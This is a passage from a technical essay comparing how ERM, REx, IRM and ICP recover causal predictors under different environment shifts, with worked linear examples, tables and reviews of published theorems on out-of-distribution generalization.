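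ERM puts some weight on X2. If v1 = vY = 1 and v2 is 1 in one environment and 3 in the other, pooling gives a = 2/3 and b = 1/3. At v2 = 100, this predictor's risk is about 11.6.

With penalties of ordinary strength, REx and IRM only approach the causal predictor. For the same two environments, the variance of the risks is b⁴, and the V-REx minimum satisfies

β·b³ + 3b = 1

b⁴ is very flat near zero, so the last bit of weight on X2 is hard to remove. Reducing b to 0.1 requires β = 700, and reducing it to 0.01 requires β = 970,000. IRMv1 behaves similarly, with b still about 0.05 when λ = 1000. A small remaining weight may not matter much in practice, since a predictor with b = 0.1 and a = 0.9 has a risk of 1.81 at v2 = 100.

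In this model, when two environments differ in one variance, the MM-REx objective equals the risk in a third environment where that variance has moved further in the same direction. With λmin = −k, the third environment here has v2 = 3 + 2k, so b = 1/(4 + 2k). This makes b 0.1 when λmin is −3 and 0.01 when λmin is −48.

ICP returns the empty set in this case. It accepts {X1}, but it also accepts the empty set because the distribution of Y has not changed, so the intersection of the accepted sets is empty. Peters and colleagues note that intervening on a descendant of Y only rules out that descendant as a parent of Y.

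Fixing X2 at a constant is a more drastic intervention, but it can be less informative for REx. Suppose all variances are 1 in one environment, and an intervention fixes X2 at zero in the other. The causal predictor and X1 + (2/3)·X2 then both have a risk of 1 in each environment. REx therefore can't distinguish between them, although the second has a risk of 45 if v2 rises to 100. If X2 is fixed at any other constant, REx favours the causal predictor. IRM returns the causal predictor even when the constant is zero.

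### A change in the target's noise

When only vY changes, equal risks require b = 1. The risk is then a²·v1 + v2, which REx minimizes by setting a = 0, so its prediction is X2. Krueger and colleagues also derive this failure, with b = 1/w2 for arbitrary coefficients.

X2 differs from Y only by N2, so its risk as a prediction of Y is v2 in every environment. The causal predictor's risk is vY, which changes between environments. If vY is 1 in one environment and 3 in the other, and v1 = v2 = 1, REx predicts Y from X2 alone and has a risk of 1 in both. If v2 then rises to 100, REx's risk also rises to 100. ERM, with a = 1/3 and b = 2/3, has a lower risk of about 44.6 at v2 = 100 and vY = 1.

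MM-REx extrapolates in this case too. Its objective is the risk in an environment where the target is even noisier than in training, and there X2 predicts Y better than X1 does. If only vY ever changes and it has no upper limit, the prediction X2 has a worst-case risk of v2, lower than that of any other linear predictor. REx fails only if the effect's mechanism or noise also changes later, which did not happen across the training environments.

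The requirement of equal risks can also make REx inaccurate on the training environments. Suppose v1 = 1, v2 = 10, and vY is 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second. REx still returns X2, with a risk of 10 in both environments. Always predicting zero has risks of 2 and 3, and the causal predictor has risks of 1 and 2. This is an extreme case of a drawback that Krueger and colleagues acknowledge: REx can't distinguish noise in the target from a poor fit and may make predictions equally bad everywhere.

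IRM requires b to be 0 or 1. With b = 0, the causal predictor and the zero predictor pass, and the causal one has the lower risk. With b = 1, the condition becomes

a² + a + v2/v1 = 0

This has real solutions only if v1 is at least 4·v2, so when v1 is smaller, IRM returns the causal predictor no matter how much the target's noise varies.

The 4 comes from the requirement that the prediction and its error be uncorrelated. If the prediction is X2, the error is N2, which is also part of the prediction, so their covariance is v2. Shrinking X2 would remove this covariance, but the right amount of shrinkage depends on vY. Subtracting a multiple of X1 can also remove it, and the right multiple doesn't depend on vY. Predicting with X2 − c·X1 lowers the covariance by c(1 − c)·v1, which is at most v1/4, so it can't remove all of the covariance if v1 is below 4·v2. For arbitrary coefficients w1 and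 w2, IRM is safe only if the part of X2's variance that comes from X1 is below 4·v2.

With v1 = 10 and v2 = 1, the two solutions are a ≈ −0.113 and a ≈ −0.887. The first gives the predictor X2 − 0.113·X1, whose risk is about 1.13 for any vY. IRM returns this non-causal predictor when the average training value of vY is above 1.13, and the causal predictor when it is below. Training on vY = 2 and vY = 4 therefore gives the non-causal predictor, whose risk rises to about 100 if v2 rises to 100.

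More environments do not help if only vY differs between them, because the non-causal predictor passes for every value of vY. With normally distributed noise, Y has the same distribution given this prediction in every environment, so IRM's approximation is not the cause. The predictor also has equal risks across environments, and REx rejects it only because predicting from X2 alone has a slightly lower risk. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) describes a related problem with binary labels, where non-causal predictors pass the IRMv1 test however many environments we add. Those predictors fail IRM's original constraint, so the approximation does cause that problem.

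When more than one predictor satisfies IRM's constraint, its choice depends on how noisy the training environments are. Training on vY = 0.5 and vY = 1 gives the causal predictor, which has a risk of 20 if vY later rises to 20, while the rejected predictor would still have a risk of 1.13. Kamath and colleagues prove that IRM can also choose a predictor that does worse in some new environments even when every stable relation can be correctly identified from the training environments. In their example, two predictors satisfy IRM's original constraint. One has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, but IRM chooses the other, whose loss is below 0.47 in the training environments and above it in some others.

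ICP rejects all four subsets of the features because the error variance changes for the empty set and {X1}, and the regression coefficients change for {X2} and {X1, X2}. It then returns the empty set. Peters and colleagues point out that ICP's guarantee still holds, because an empty set contains no false causes, but the method has lost its power to find the true ones. ICP does not test X2 − 0.113·X1, because it only compares ordinary regressions on subsets of the features.

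### The example from the IRM paper

In Example 1 of Arjovsky and colleagues, v1 and vY rise together from 10 to 20 while v2 stays at 1. Writing u for the common value of v1 and vY, the risk is

[(a + b − 1)² + (b − 1)²]·u + b²

Equal risks require both squares to be zero, so b = 1 and a = 0. REx therefore returns X2, with a risk of 1 in both environments.

The IRMv1 condition is

[(a + b)(a + b − 1) + b(b − 1)]·u + b² = 0

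The condition can hold at both values of u only if b = 0, and then a must be 0 or 1. IRM returns the causal predictor, with risks of 10 and 20. The extra solutions from the previous case do not appear, even though v1 is more than four times v2, because v1 now also changes.

ERM minimises the risk at the average value of u, which is 15. Its solution is a = 1/16 and b = 15/16, consistent with the large coefficient on X2 that the paper describes. Group DRO minimises the risk in the noisier environment and gives X2 slightly more weight. MM-REx with λmin = −1 minimises the risk at u = 30 and gives X2 even more weight. The last two columns of the table show the effect of raising v2 to 100.

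| Method | a, b | Risk at u = 10 | Risk at u = 20 | u = 10, v2 = 100 | u = 20, v2 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1/16, 15/16 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 87.9 | 88.0 |
| Group DRO | 1/21, 20/21 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 90.7 | 90.7 |
| MM-REx, λmin = −1 | 1/31, 30/31 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| REx, exact equality | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| IRM | 1, 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |

In this example, a stronger REx penalty moves the predictor further from the causal one. IRM avoids this, but its training risk is at least ten times that of the other methods. The higher training risk is worthwhile only if the effect's noise or mechanism may change a lot. At u = 10, v2 has to exceed about 11.3 before the causal predictor is more accurate than ERM's.

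If only the noise level u changes, ERM's predictor has a lower risk than the causal predictor whenever u is above 0.88. At u = 100, ERM's risk is about 1.3 and the causal predictor's is 100. The causal predictor has the lower risk when the noise is very low. At u = 0.1, its risk is 0.1 and ERM's is about 0.88. Arjovsky and colleagues write that robust learning gives predictors that work well for noise levels between the two training values, while IRM's predictor works well for all noise levels. This is misleading if "works well" means a low error, but it is true of the prediction rule, since X1 is the best prediction of Y from X1 at every noise level.

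The paper also argues that methods that look for a representation with the same distribution in every environment would fail here, because the distribution of X1 itself changes. This is true for linear representations, since the variance of a·X1 + b·X2 is [(a + b)² + b²]·u + b²·v2, which is constant across environments only if a = b = 0. ICP again rejects every subset, as predicted in the paper.

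### Changes in several noises at once

When more than one variance changes, two environments may not be enough to identify the causal predictor, even if the target's noise variance is fixed. Suppose vY = 1, and (v1, v2) is (1, 4) in one environment and (4, 1) in the other. The causal predictor has a risk of 1 in both environments, but X1 + X2/6 has a risk of 5/6 in both, because the increase in one noise variance exactly offsets the decrease in the other. REx returns either this predictor or (2/3)·X1 + X2/6, which has the same risk. IRM returns approximately 0.86·X1 + 0.17·X2. Adding a third environment with v1 = v2 = 4 leads both methods to the causal predictor.

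The predictors that satisfy the IRMv1 condition in one environment form an ellipse in the plane of a and b. In the general version in Arjovsky and colleagues, they form an ellipsoid, and the predictors that pass lie where the ellipsoids of all environments intersect. In the three-variable model, every ellipse goes through the zero predictor, the causal predictor and the environment's own best predictor. Two ellipses can cross at up to four points, so with two environments, up to two predictors besides the zero and causal ones may pass. If three environments have linearly independent values of (v1, vY, v2), all three weights in the IRMv1 condition must be zero, and only the causal and zero predictors pass.

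IRM can therefore handle changes in all three noises, given enough suitable environments. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) uses a version of Example 1 in which the environment affects the noise of every variable, and likewise concludes that only the regression on the cause carries over to new environments.

REx can't find the causal predictor in this setting. If vY and v2 both rise from one environment to the next, and v1 does not fall, every predictor has a higher risk in the second environment, since (b − 1)² and b² can't both be zero. A very strong penalty then makes the gap between the risks as small as possible. If the two variances rise by dY and d2, the result is

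b = dY / (dY + d2), a = 1 − b

The weight on X2 thus depends on which noise changed more. For example, if v1 stays at 1 and (vY, v2) goes from (1, 1) to (2, 4), REx approaches a = 3/4 and b = 1/4. With a third environment where (vY, v2) = (1, 4), IRM finds the causal predictor, but V-REx with a very strong penalty still has b ≈ 0.29.

In a finite sample, the cause and the target's noise are slightly correlated by chance, so under IRM each environment's ellipse narrowly misses the causal predictor. The ellipses all still pass through the zero predictor, which may then be the only point they share. Kamath and colleagues describe the same problem in their binary task, where small errors in the estimated environments leave only the zero predictor if the condition must hold exactly. A moderate penalty allows small violations of the condition, so a larger λ isn't always better.

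### Changes in the target's mean

Suppose now that Y has an intercept c that differs between environments:

Y = X1 + c + NY

The mean of Y given X1 is X1 + c, and c differs between environments, so no rule based on X1 alone is correct in all of them. The training environments give no information about c in a new environment. The same is true if the coefficient of X1 changes. Neither method can be expected to succeed here, because both papers assume that such changes do not occur. If a method does well anyway, it is because X2 reflects the change in Y.

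IRMv1 may not detect a changed intercept. For the predictor X1, the expected product of prediction and error is −c times the mean of X1. If that mean is zero, the penalty is zero in every environment, although the predictor is wrong by c on average. IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling the prediction would reduce the error, and rescaling a mean-zero prediction can't correct a constant offset. If the mean is nonzero, IRMv1 detects the change.

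For example, let c be −1 in one environment and 1 in the other, with all variances equal to 1 and an intercept allowed in the predictor. The best pooled predictor is X1/3 + (2/3)·X2, with a risk of 2/3 in both environments. Because its risks are equal and it passes the IRMv1 test, all three methods return it. At c = 5, its risk is 3.3, compared with 26 for the causal predictor, but at c = 1 and v2 = 100, its risk is about 44.7, compared with 2 for the causal predictor.

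No linear representation satisfies IRM's original constraint in this example. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether the penalty and risk terms of IRMv1 together rule out every non-invariant predictor. These terms do not rule out X1/3 + (2/3)·X2, which is non-invariant.

Adding a third environment with c = 0 changes the predictor REx returns. The risk is a quadratic function of c, which can't take the same value at three points unless it is constant, so REx must set b = 1 and return X2 alone.

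A changed coefficient has a worse effect on IRM. Let the coefficient of X1 in Y's equation be 1 in one environment and 2 in the other, with all variances equal to 1. ERM and REx both return a = 2/3 and b = 5/9, with a risk of 5/9 in each environment. The causal predictor of the first environment fails the IRMv1 test in the second. Apart from the zero predictor, the only predictor that passes in both has a ≈ 0.37 and b ≈ −0.14. Its risks are about 1.91 and 4.95, only slightly lower than the zero predictor's 2 and 5.

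An experimenter can also set Y at random in one environment. If all variances are 1 in the other environment and the randomised Y keeps its variance of 2, REx and IRM both return the predictor (2/3)·X2, which does not use the cause.

ICP accepts {X2} here, although X2 is a false cause. It also accepts the empty set because the distribution of Y is the same in both environments, so the intersection of the accepted sets is empty. Peters and colleagues show that this safeguard holds generally under some assumptions. If a change in the target makes ICP accept a set with a false cause, ICP should also accept another set that contains only direct or indirect causes of the target.

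### The cases side by side

The table gives the coefficients a and b that each method returns, and the set of causes that ICP returns. Variances not mentioned are 1, and the variance of Y remains 2 in the last row.

| Difference between the training environments | ERM | REx | IRM | ICP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 takes any two values | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | {X1} |
| v2 = 1 and 3 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | empty |
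| vY = 1 and 3 | 1/3, 2/3 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | empty |
| vY = 2 and 4, with v1 = 10 | 1/4, 3/4 | 0, 1 | −0.113, 1 | empty |
| v1 = vY = 10 and 20 (Example 1) | 1/16, 15/16 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | empty |
| Intercept of Y = −1 and 1 | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/3, 2/3 (IRMv1) | empty |
| Coefficient of X1 = 1 and 2 | 2/3, 5/9 | 2/3, 5/9 | 0.37, −0.14 | empty |
| Y set at random in one environment | 2/11, 7/11 | 0, 2/3 | 0, 2/3 | empty |

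## General theorems on when REx and IRM recover the causal predictor

The three-variable model has only one cause and one effect. Theorems for REx, IRM and ICP hold for any number of features, assuming unlimited data from each environment. Each theorem combines an assumption about the target with a condition on how the training environments differ.

### The assumptions of the REx theorems

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* contains two theorems about causal prediction, which share three assumptions:

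- The features include all direct causes of the target.
- The environments differ only through interventions on the features.
- The target's noise does not vary with the input. More precisely, the causal predictor has the same expected loss at every value of the features.

Without the last assumption, an intervention on a feature can change the causal predictor's risk. Suppose the target has one cause, X, which is 0 or 1, and the target's noise has variance 1 when X = 0 and 4 when X = 1. If X = 1 in 20% of cases, the causal predictor's risk is 0.8·1 + 0.2·4 = 1.6. If an intervention raises that share to 80%, the risk is 0.2·1 + 0.8·4 = 3.4. The target's mechanism is the same in both environments, but REx rejects the causal predictor because its risks differ.

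REx instead returns a predictor whose risk is 4 in both environments. Each risk is a weighted average of the expected squared errors at X = 0 and X = 1, and the weights differ between environments, so the risks are equal only if the two errors are equal. The error at X = 1 can't be lower than 4, so REx predicts the correct mean there and is wrong by √3 ≈ 1.73 at X = 0, which raises the error at X = 0 from 1 to 4. IRM accepts the causal predictor, because the mean of Y given X has not changed.

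The assumption is especially strict in classification. With cross-entropy loss, it requires the target to be equally uncertain at every value of its causes. For a binary target, the probability of a positive label must then be either p or 1 − p, for some fixed p. Logistic regression violates the assumption because this probability changes gradually with the features. The lowest possible expected cross-entropy is 0.33 at a probability of 0.9 and 0.67 at a probability of 0.6, so an environment with more borderline cases has a higher risk even under the correct model.

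Krueger and colleagues mention that they could have assumed a fixed distribution of the features instead, but they consider this hard to justify because interventions on the features can change that distribution.

### Three interventions per feature

For linear models with squared error and normally distributed noise, REx is guaranteed to find the correct coefficients if the environments include three interventions on each feature, each fixing that feature at a different value (Theorem 1). The proof adapts an argument from Peters and colleagues.

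Write the target as Y = Σ γᵢXᵢ + ε and the prediction as Σ βᵢXᵢ. With αᵢ = γᵢ − βᵢ, the error is

Y − prediction = Σ αᵢXᵢ + ε

Suppose some coefficients are wrong, so that some αᵢ are not zero. Among the features with wrong coefficients, choose one, Xⱼ, that is not a direct or indirect cause of any of the others. Such a feature exists because the causal graph has no cycles. Let S be the rest of the error, so that the error is αⱼXⱼ + S.

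An intervention that fixes Xⱼ at a value x does not change the distribution of S, because S contains only the target's noise and features that do not depend on Xⱼ. The risk after the intervention is therefore

αⱼ²·x² + 2αⱼ·E[S]·x + E[S²]

Equal risks require this to match the risk without the intervention, which is E[(αⱼXⱼ + S)²]. Subtracting one from the other gives a quadratic equation in x:

αⱼ²·x² + 2αⱼ·E[S]·x − E[αⱼ²Xⱼ² + 2αⱼXⱼS] = 0

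The last term has the wrong sign in the paper, but this doesn't affect the argument. Since αⱼ is not zero, at most two values of x solve the equation, so three interventions at different values can't all leave the risk unchanged. This contradicts the assumption that the risks are equal, so all the coefficients must be correct.

In the three-variable model, Xⱼ is X2 whenever b is not zero. Fixing X2 at x gives a risk of

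(a − 1)²·v1 + vY + b²·x²

Two interventions may not be enough, because x = 1 and x = −1 give the same risk for every b. Adding x = 0 forces b = 0. The same step applied to X1 then gives a = 1.

The proof uses only the equality of risks across environments. REx also selects the predictor with the lowest risk among those that satisfy this equality, so it often needs fewer environments than the theorem requires. For example, the theorem requires six interventions in the three-variable model, but REx finds the causal predictor from two environments that differ only in v2.

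### What ICP needs

Peters and colleagues prove that ICP finds all direct causes in a linear model with normal noise if there is one environment without interventions and one intervention on each feature. Each intervention must fix its feature at a value other than the feature's usual mean.

One value is enough for ICP because it compares the whole distribution of the errors, including their mean. In the notation of the REx proof, fixing Xⱼ at x changes the mean error from αⱼ·E[Xⱼ] + E[S] to αⱼ·x + E[S]. These are equal only if x is the usual mean of Xⱼ. ICP's condition on the mean is linear in x and has one solution, while REx's condition on the mean square is quadratic and has up to two.

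ICP also recovers the causal predictor when interventions rescale the noise, provided they change its variance and each feature has an environment in which only its own noise changes. Another result needs only two environments, where independent random factors rescale the noise of every feature at once in the second.

REx and IRM have no comparable guarantee for two environments. When (v1, v2) changed from (1, 4) to (4, 1) in the three-variable model, both methods kept some weight on X2, because the changes in v1 and v2 cancelled for certain combinations of a and b. ICP returns {X1} in that case, because none of the regressions it tests uses those combinations.

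ICP can also fail where REx succeeds. Peters and colleagues give an example with two causes, here called A and B:

B = −A + NB, Y = A + B + NY

All noises have mean zero, and A and NB have the same distribution. One intervention fixes A at zero and another fixes B at zero, which are their usual means. Y is NB + NY without intervention and when A is fixed, and A + NY when B is fixed, so its distribution is the same in all three environments. ICP therefore accepts the empty set and returns no causes.

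REx finds the causal predictor from the same environments. Let the errors in the coefficients of A and B be α and δ, and let all noise variances be 1. The three risks are 1 + (α − δ)² + δ², 1 + δ² and 1 + α². They are equal only if α = δ, and the equal risks are lowest when α = δ = 0. Always predicting zero also gives equal risks, but they are 2 instead of 1.

### Every possible intervention

Theorem 2 of Krueger and colleagues drops the linearity assumption. The predictor can be any function that returns a probability distribution for Y, and the environments include every possible intervention on the features. The loss must be a strictly proper scoring rule, such as cross-entropy, so that only the true distribution minimises the expected loss. Under these conditions, REx returns the true distribution of Y given its causes.

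The first of the proof's two steps shows that the causal predictor has the same risk in every environment. This holds because interventions on the features don't change how Y depends on its causes and, under the noise assumption, the causal predictor has the same expected loss at every value of those causes.

The second step rules out every other predictor. Suppose a predictor g differs from the causal one at some point x. One of the environments fixes all the features at x, where Y follows its true distribution given its causes. Because the scoring rule is strictly proper, g has a higher risk than the causal predictor in that environment. If g also has the same risk in every environment, its risk is higher than the causal predictor's in all of them, so REx doesn't choose it.

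Minimising the worst-case risk also recovers the causal predictor, by the same argument. The causal predictor's worst-case risk is the constant from the first step, and every other predictor's risk exceeds it in at least one environment. Theorem 2 therefore gives no reason to prefer REx to group DRO if we have all the environments. ERM is different because its solution depends on how much data each environment contributes.

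Krueger and colleagues intend the theorem only as insight into how REx relates to causality, because it requires uncountably many environments. In practice, we have a few environments, and most of them do not fix every feature to a single value.

### Which changes in the target IRM allows

In Definition 7 of Arjovsky and colleagues, an intervention is valid if the causal graph still has no cycles, the target's mean given its direct causes stays the same, and its variance given those causes stays within a finite range. The definition allows heteroskedastic noise, whose variance can change between interventions and with the values of the causes. The limit on the variance keeps the worst-case risk finite.

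The paper also states, without proof, that three properties of a predictor are equivalent when the environments include all valid interventions: being invariant, having the lowest worst-case risk, and returning the target's mean given its direct causes. We would want a predictor with these properties, but training provides only a few of these environments.

Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that IRM assumes less about the target than they do. They say that forbidding interventions on the target is "not overly restrictive", and they leave a version of REx that allows such interventions to future work.

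The reply seems too optimistic for many applications. For example, two hospitals may measure the same outcome with instruments of different precision, which changes the target's noise but not its mean. Forbidding interventions on the target also doesn't help when the noise varies with the input. REx failed in the example with variances 1 and 4 even though nobody intervened on the target. REx needs two restrictions on the noise that IRM doesn't need.

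### Theorem 9 and general position

Theorem 9 of Arjovsky and colleagues gives conditions under which invariance across the training environments implies invariance across all environments. It assumes that the target is a linear function of some causal variables plus noise that has mean zero and is independent of them. The observed features X may be a linear mixture of the causal variables and other variables, as long as some fixed linear map recovers the causal variables from X.

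This result is more general than ICP's because it doesn't require normal noise, a particular type of intervention, or a causal graph. The causal variables also don't have to be among the observed features.

Let d be the number of features and r the rank of the representation Φ, which is the number of independent linear combinations of the features that it keeps. Write g for the coefficients of the causal predictor in terms of X, so that Y = g·X + ε, and v for the coefficients of the predictor that we are testing. The best classifier on top of Φ gives this predictor in environment e if

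Φqₑ = 0, where qₑ = Eₑ[XXᵀ](v − g) − Eₑ[Xε]

The training environments are in "linear general position of degree r" if they satisfy two conditions. There must be more than d − r + d/r of them. In addition, for every nonzero vector u, the vectors

Eₑ[XXᵀ]u − Eₑ[Xε]

from the different environments must span more than d − r dimensions.

To prove this by contradiction, suppose a representation Φ of rank r passes in all training environments but v differs from g. Let u = v − g. General position implies that the vectors qₑ span more than d − r dimensions. However, Φ maps each of them to zero, and its null space has only d − r dimensions. This is a contradiction, so v must equal g.

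The theorem requires fewer environments as the rank of the representation rises. With ten features, it requires at least 20 environments for rank 1, eight for rank 5, and three for rank 9. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic, because two environments were often enough in their experiments. They suggest that in those problems only the causal representation can give the same mean of the target in both environments.

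*Invariant Risk Minimization* proves that general position almost always holds, in the sense that the exceptions have measure zero among all possible values of the matrices Eₑ[XXᵀ]. But real interventions don't choose these matrices at random. If an intervention changes only one or two mechanisms, most of the relations between the features stay the same, and the environments may be among the exceptions.

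The three-variable model is an example. For the predictor a·X1 + b·X2, the two components of qₑ are

v1·(a + b − 1) and v1·(a + b − 1) + b·(vY + v2) − vY

For the causal predictor, qₑ is (0, −vY). Φ must map this vector to zero, so it must ignore X2 and has rank 1. General position of degree 1 requires the vectors qₑ to span both dimensions for every non-causal choice of a and b. This condition fails when a + b = 1, because the first component of qₑ is then zero in every environment and the vectors span at most one dimension.

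The condition therefore fails however many environments there are, as long as only the noise variances change, and Theorem 9 gives no guarantee. Yet three environments with linearly independent values of (v1, vY, v2) are enough for IRM to find the causal predictor in this model, so general position is sufficient but not necessary. This obstacle to general position disappears if the coefficient of Y in the equation for X2 also differs between environments.

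### Too few environments

Theorem 9 describes the representations Φ that satisfy the invariance constraint. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that it doesn't show that Φ has a high rank when it minimises IRM's objective. They analyse the solution of that objective in a model of classification.

In this model, the target y is +1 or −1, and the features form two normally distributed groups. The invariant features have mean y·μc and variance σc², which are the same in every environment. The environmental features have mean y·μe and variance σe², which depend on the environment. The observed data are a function of both groups, and we could in principle recover both groups from the data. The model generates y before the features, but the same distribution of y and the invariant features could also arise if those features caused y.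 The goal is therefore the best predictor based on the invariant features, whether they cause y or y causes them.

When the observed data are a linear function of the invariant and environmental features, the result depends on how the number of environments compares with the number of environmental features, dₑ. If there are more than dₑ environments, then, apart from exceptional cases, every linear representation that satisfies IRM's constraint with a nonzero classifier uses only invariant features. If there are dₑ or fewer environments and their means are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses environmental features and has a lower risk than the best invariant predictor, so the solution of the IRM objective depends on environmental features.

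The proof constructs this representation by finding a combination of the environmental features whose ratio of mean to variance is the same in every environment. The best coefficient for a normally distributed feature is twice this ratio, so it is also the same in every environment.

This example has two environmental features, each with variance 1, and one invariant feature with mean y and variance 1. The environmental features have means (2y, 0) in the first environment and (0, 2y) in the second, so each is useful in one environment and pure noise in the other. The sum of the two environmental features has mean 2y and variance 2 in both environments, so its best coefficient is 2 in each. The following table gives the accuracy of three predictors when both labels are equally common.

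| Features used | Both training environments | New environment with means (−2y, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 84% | 84% |
| Sum of environmental features | 92% | 8% |
| Both | 96% | 28% |

All three predictors satisfy IRM's original constraint in the training environments, and the last one scores best on IRM's objective. A third environment with means (y, 0) would rule out both predictors that use the sum, because the best coefficient for the sum there is 1 instead of 2.

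The second row of the table illustrates another result from the paper, that a predictor using only environmental features can pass and also beat the best invariant predictor in training. This happens if the chosen combination of environmental features separates the two labels better than the invariant features do and the labels are not too unbalanced.

REx has the same weakness. In the example, each of the three predictors has the same risk in both training environments, so REx rejects none of them. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the environmental features have the same variance in every environment. They also prove a version for 0-1 loss (the share of wrong predictions) that does not require equal variances.

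A simulation tested the linear result with three invariant and six environmental features. The invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy, and the environmental features allowed 99.8% on data like the training data. With six or fewer environments, IRM performed about as well as ERM and failed when the correlations were reversed. With more than six, it performed much more like the best invariant predictor. In some runs, it succeeded with exactly six, possibly because the optimiser had trouble finding the better non-invariant solution. Training was unstable, and the penalty and learning rate needed careful tuning.

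The numbers of environments in these theorems vary widely. The next table compares them for nine features, three of which are causal or invariant.

| Result | Sufficient number of environments | Type of difference |
|---|---|---|
| ICP, fixed values | 10 | One without interventions and one per feature |
| ICP, simultaneous noise changes | 2 | Random rescaling of every feature's noise |
| REx, Theorem 1 | 27 | Three fixed values per feature |
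| IRM, Theorem 9, rank 3 | 10 | Linear general position |
| IRM, Rosenfeld and colleagues | 7 | Means and variances of the environmental features |

Only the last result comes with a proof that one fewer environment is not enough. The results assume different models, so the table is not a ranking of the methods. In images, hundreds of features could easily vary with the environment, but most datasets have only a few environments.

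### Nonlinear representations

Arjovsky and colleagues hoped for a similar result for nonlinear representations, in which each environment removes one degree of freedom, but could not prove one. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that this intuition is wrong. They construct a representation that appears invariant in training but depends on the environmental features almost everywhere else.

The construction places balls around μe and −μe, the means of the environmental features for the two labels in each training environment. If an example's environmental features lie inside any ball, the representation returns only the invariant features. Otherwise, it returns both the invariant and environmental features, and the classifier makes the same prediction as ERM. The balls are large enough to contain nearly all the training data, so the IRM penalty is close to zero.

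In high dimensions, very few training examples lie outside the balls. If there are 100 environmental features with variance 1 and each ball has a radius of √200 ≈ 14.1, the paper's bound implies that at most about four in a million do. We would need a very large sample to distinguish this predictor from the best invariant one.

Most examples from new environments fall outside the balls. The paper's bound guarantees this only when the new mean is far from the training means. With five training environments, a distance of about 44 ensures that the predictor agrees with ERM on more than 99.9% of new examples. A direct calculation shows that much smaller distances are enough. Two means whose entries are independent standard normal draws are typically about 14.1 apart. If a new mean is that far from a training mean, the squared distance from a new example to the training mean averages 300, with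 a standard deviation of about 32. The ball ends at a squared distance of 200, so nearly all new examples lie outside it.

If the correlations also reverse strongly enough in the new environment, the theorem gives an error rate of at least about 97.5%. The theorem excludes balls around both μe and −μe, so this bound does not apply to an exact reversal of a single training environment. The new mean has to be a reversed combination of training means that is far from every μe and −μe.

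The same predictor is also a counterexample for REx. Its error rate can differ between training environments only because of the few examples outside the balls, so the variance of its risks is tiny. Any method that evaluates predictors only by their behaviour on the training environments would have difficulty rejecting it. The theorem proves only that such a predictor exists and doesn't show that a neural network would learn it. But it rules out any guarantee for arbitrary nonlinear representations that relies only on a small penalty and a low training risk. A guarantee would also need to restrict the functions the network can represent or the new environments it may encounter.

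### Where IRMv1 fails and the original constraint does not

The failures that Rosenfeld and colleagues found for linear features affect both IRMv1 and IRM's original constraint, and more environments can prevent them. The failure that Kamath and colleagues found with binary labels affects only IRMv1. A small example shows how IRMv1 can fail in this way.

Let the target Y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The feature X1 agrees with Y 90% of the time in every environment, and X2 agrees with it at a rate that varies. The two features are independent given Y. Write c for the correlation between X2 and Y, which is 0.8 when they agree 90% of the time. For squared error and a prediction u·X1 + w·X2, the IRMv1 condition is

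u² + w² − 0.8·u + c·w·(1.6·u − 1) = 0

This condition can hold at more than one value of c only if the coefficient of c is zero. That happens when w = 0, which gives the zero predictor and the stable predictor 0.8·X1, or when u = 0.625, which gives two predictors with w ≈ ±0.331. The latter two use X2 but satisfy the condition in every environment, because it no longer depends on c.

Suppose X2 agrees with Y 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. The predictor 0.625·X1 + 0.331·X2 has risks of 0.24 and 0.30, while the stable predictor has a risk of 0.36 in both. IRMv1 therefore returns the predictor that uses X2. If X2 later agrees with Y only 10% of the time, this predictor's risk rises to 0.76.

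This predictor violates IRM's original constraint because, when both features are +1, the mean of Y is 0.98 in the first training environment and 0.95 in the second, so no single prediction is best in both. It satisfies IRMv1's constraint because rescaling it would not reduce the risk in either environment. IRMv1's extra solutions exist only if X1, the stable feature, agrees with Y at least about 85% of the time, so a noisier stable feature would avoid the problem.

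REx returns the stable predictor in this example. The risks are equal only if w·(1.6·u − 2) = 0, so w = 0 or u = 1.25. The lowest risk is 0.36 when w = 0 and 0.56 when u = 1.25. The noise assumption of the REx theorems holds here because Y is equally uncertain at both values of X1 and in every environment.

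## Repairs for changes in the target: noise baselines and other conditions

REx rejects the causal predictor when the target's noise changes, because that predictor's risk is vY. An obvious repair is to subtract a baseline rₑ from the risk in each environment and equalise the adjusted risks Rₑ(f) − rₑ. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* describes the baseline as an environment's difficulty or irreducible risk. Arjovsky and colleagues discuss the same correction for group DRO, where a suitable baseline stops the noisiest environment from dominating training.

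A baseline that doesn't depend on the predictor only shifts each environment's risk by a constant, so it has no effect on ERM and affects REx only if it differs between environments.

### Three baselines in the three-variable model

Suppose first that we know the true noise variance vY and subtract it. The adjusted risk is

(a + b − 1)²·v1 + b(b − 2)·vY + b²·v2

After subtracting the noise variance vY, the causal predictor's risk is zero in every environment. If only vY changes, the adjusted risks are equal only when b is 0 or 2, and REx chooses the causal predictor because b = 2 gives a higher risk. REx also returns the causal predictor in Example 1, where v1 and vY rise together from 10 to 20.

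Two environments may still be too few for REx to find the causal predictor. If v1 = 1 in both, and (vY, v2) is (1, 1) in one and (2, 4) in the other, the predictor X1/2 + X2/2 has an adjusted risk of −0.5 in both environments, so REx selects it over the causal predictor. Adding a third environment with (vY, v2) = (1, 4) rules it out.

The larger difficulty is that we don't observe vY. To estimate it, we would have to regress Y on its direct causes, and if we knew those, we wouldn't need REx. We can estimate an instrument's precision from repeated measurements, but vY also includes every other influence on Y that the causes don't explain.

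We can observe the variance of Y, which is v1 + vY. Subtracting it gives

(a + b)(a + b − 2)·v1 + b(b − 2)·vY + b²·v2

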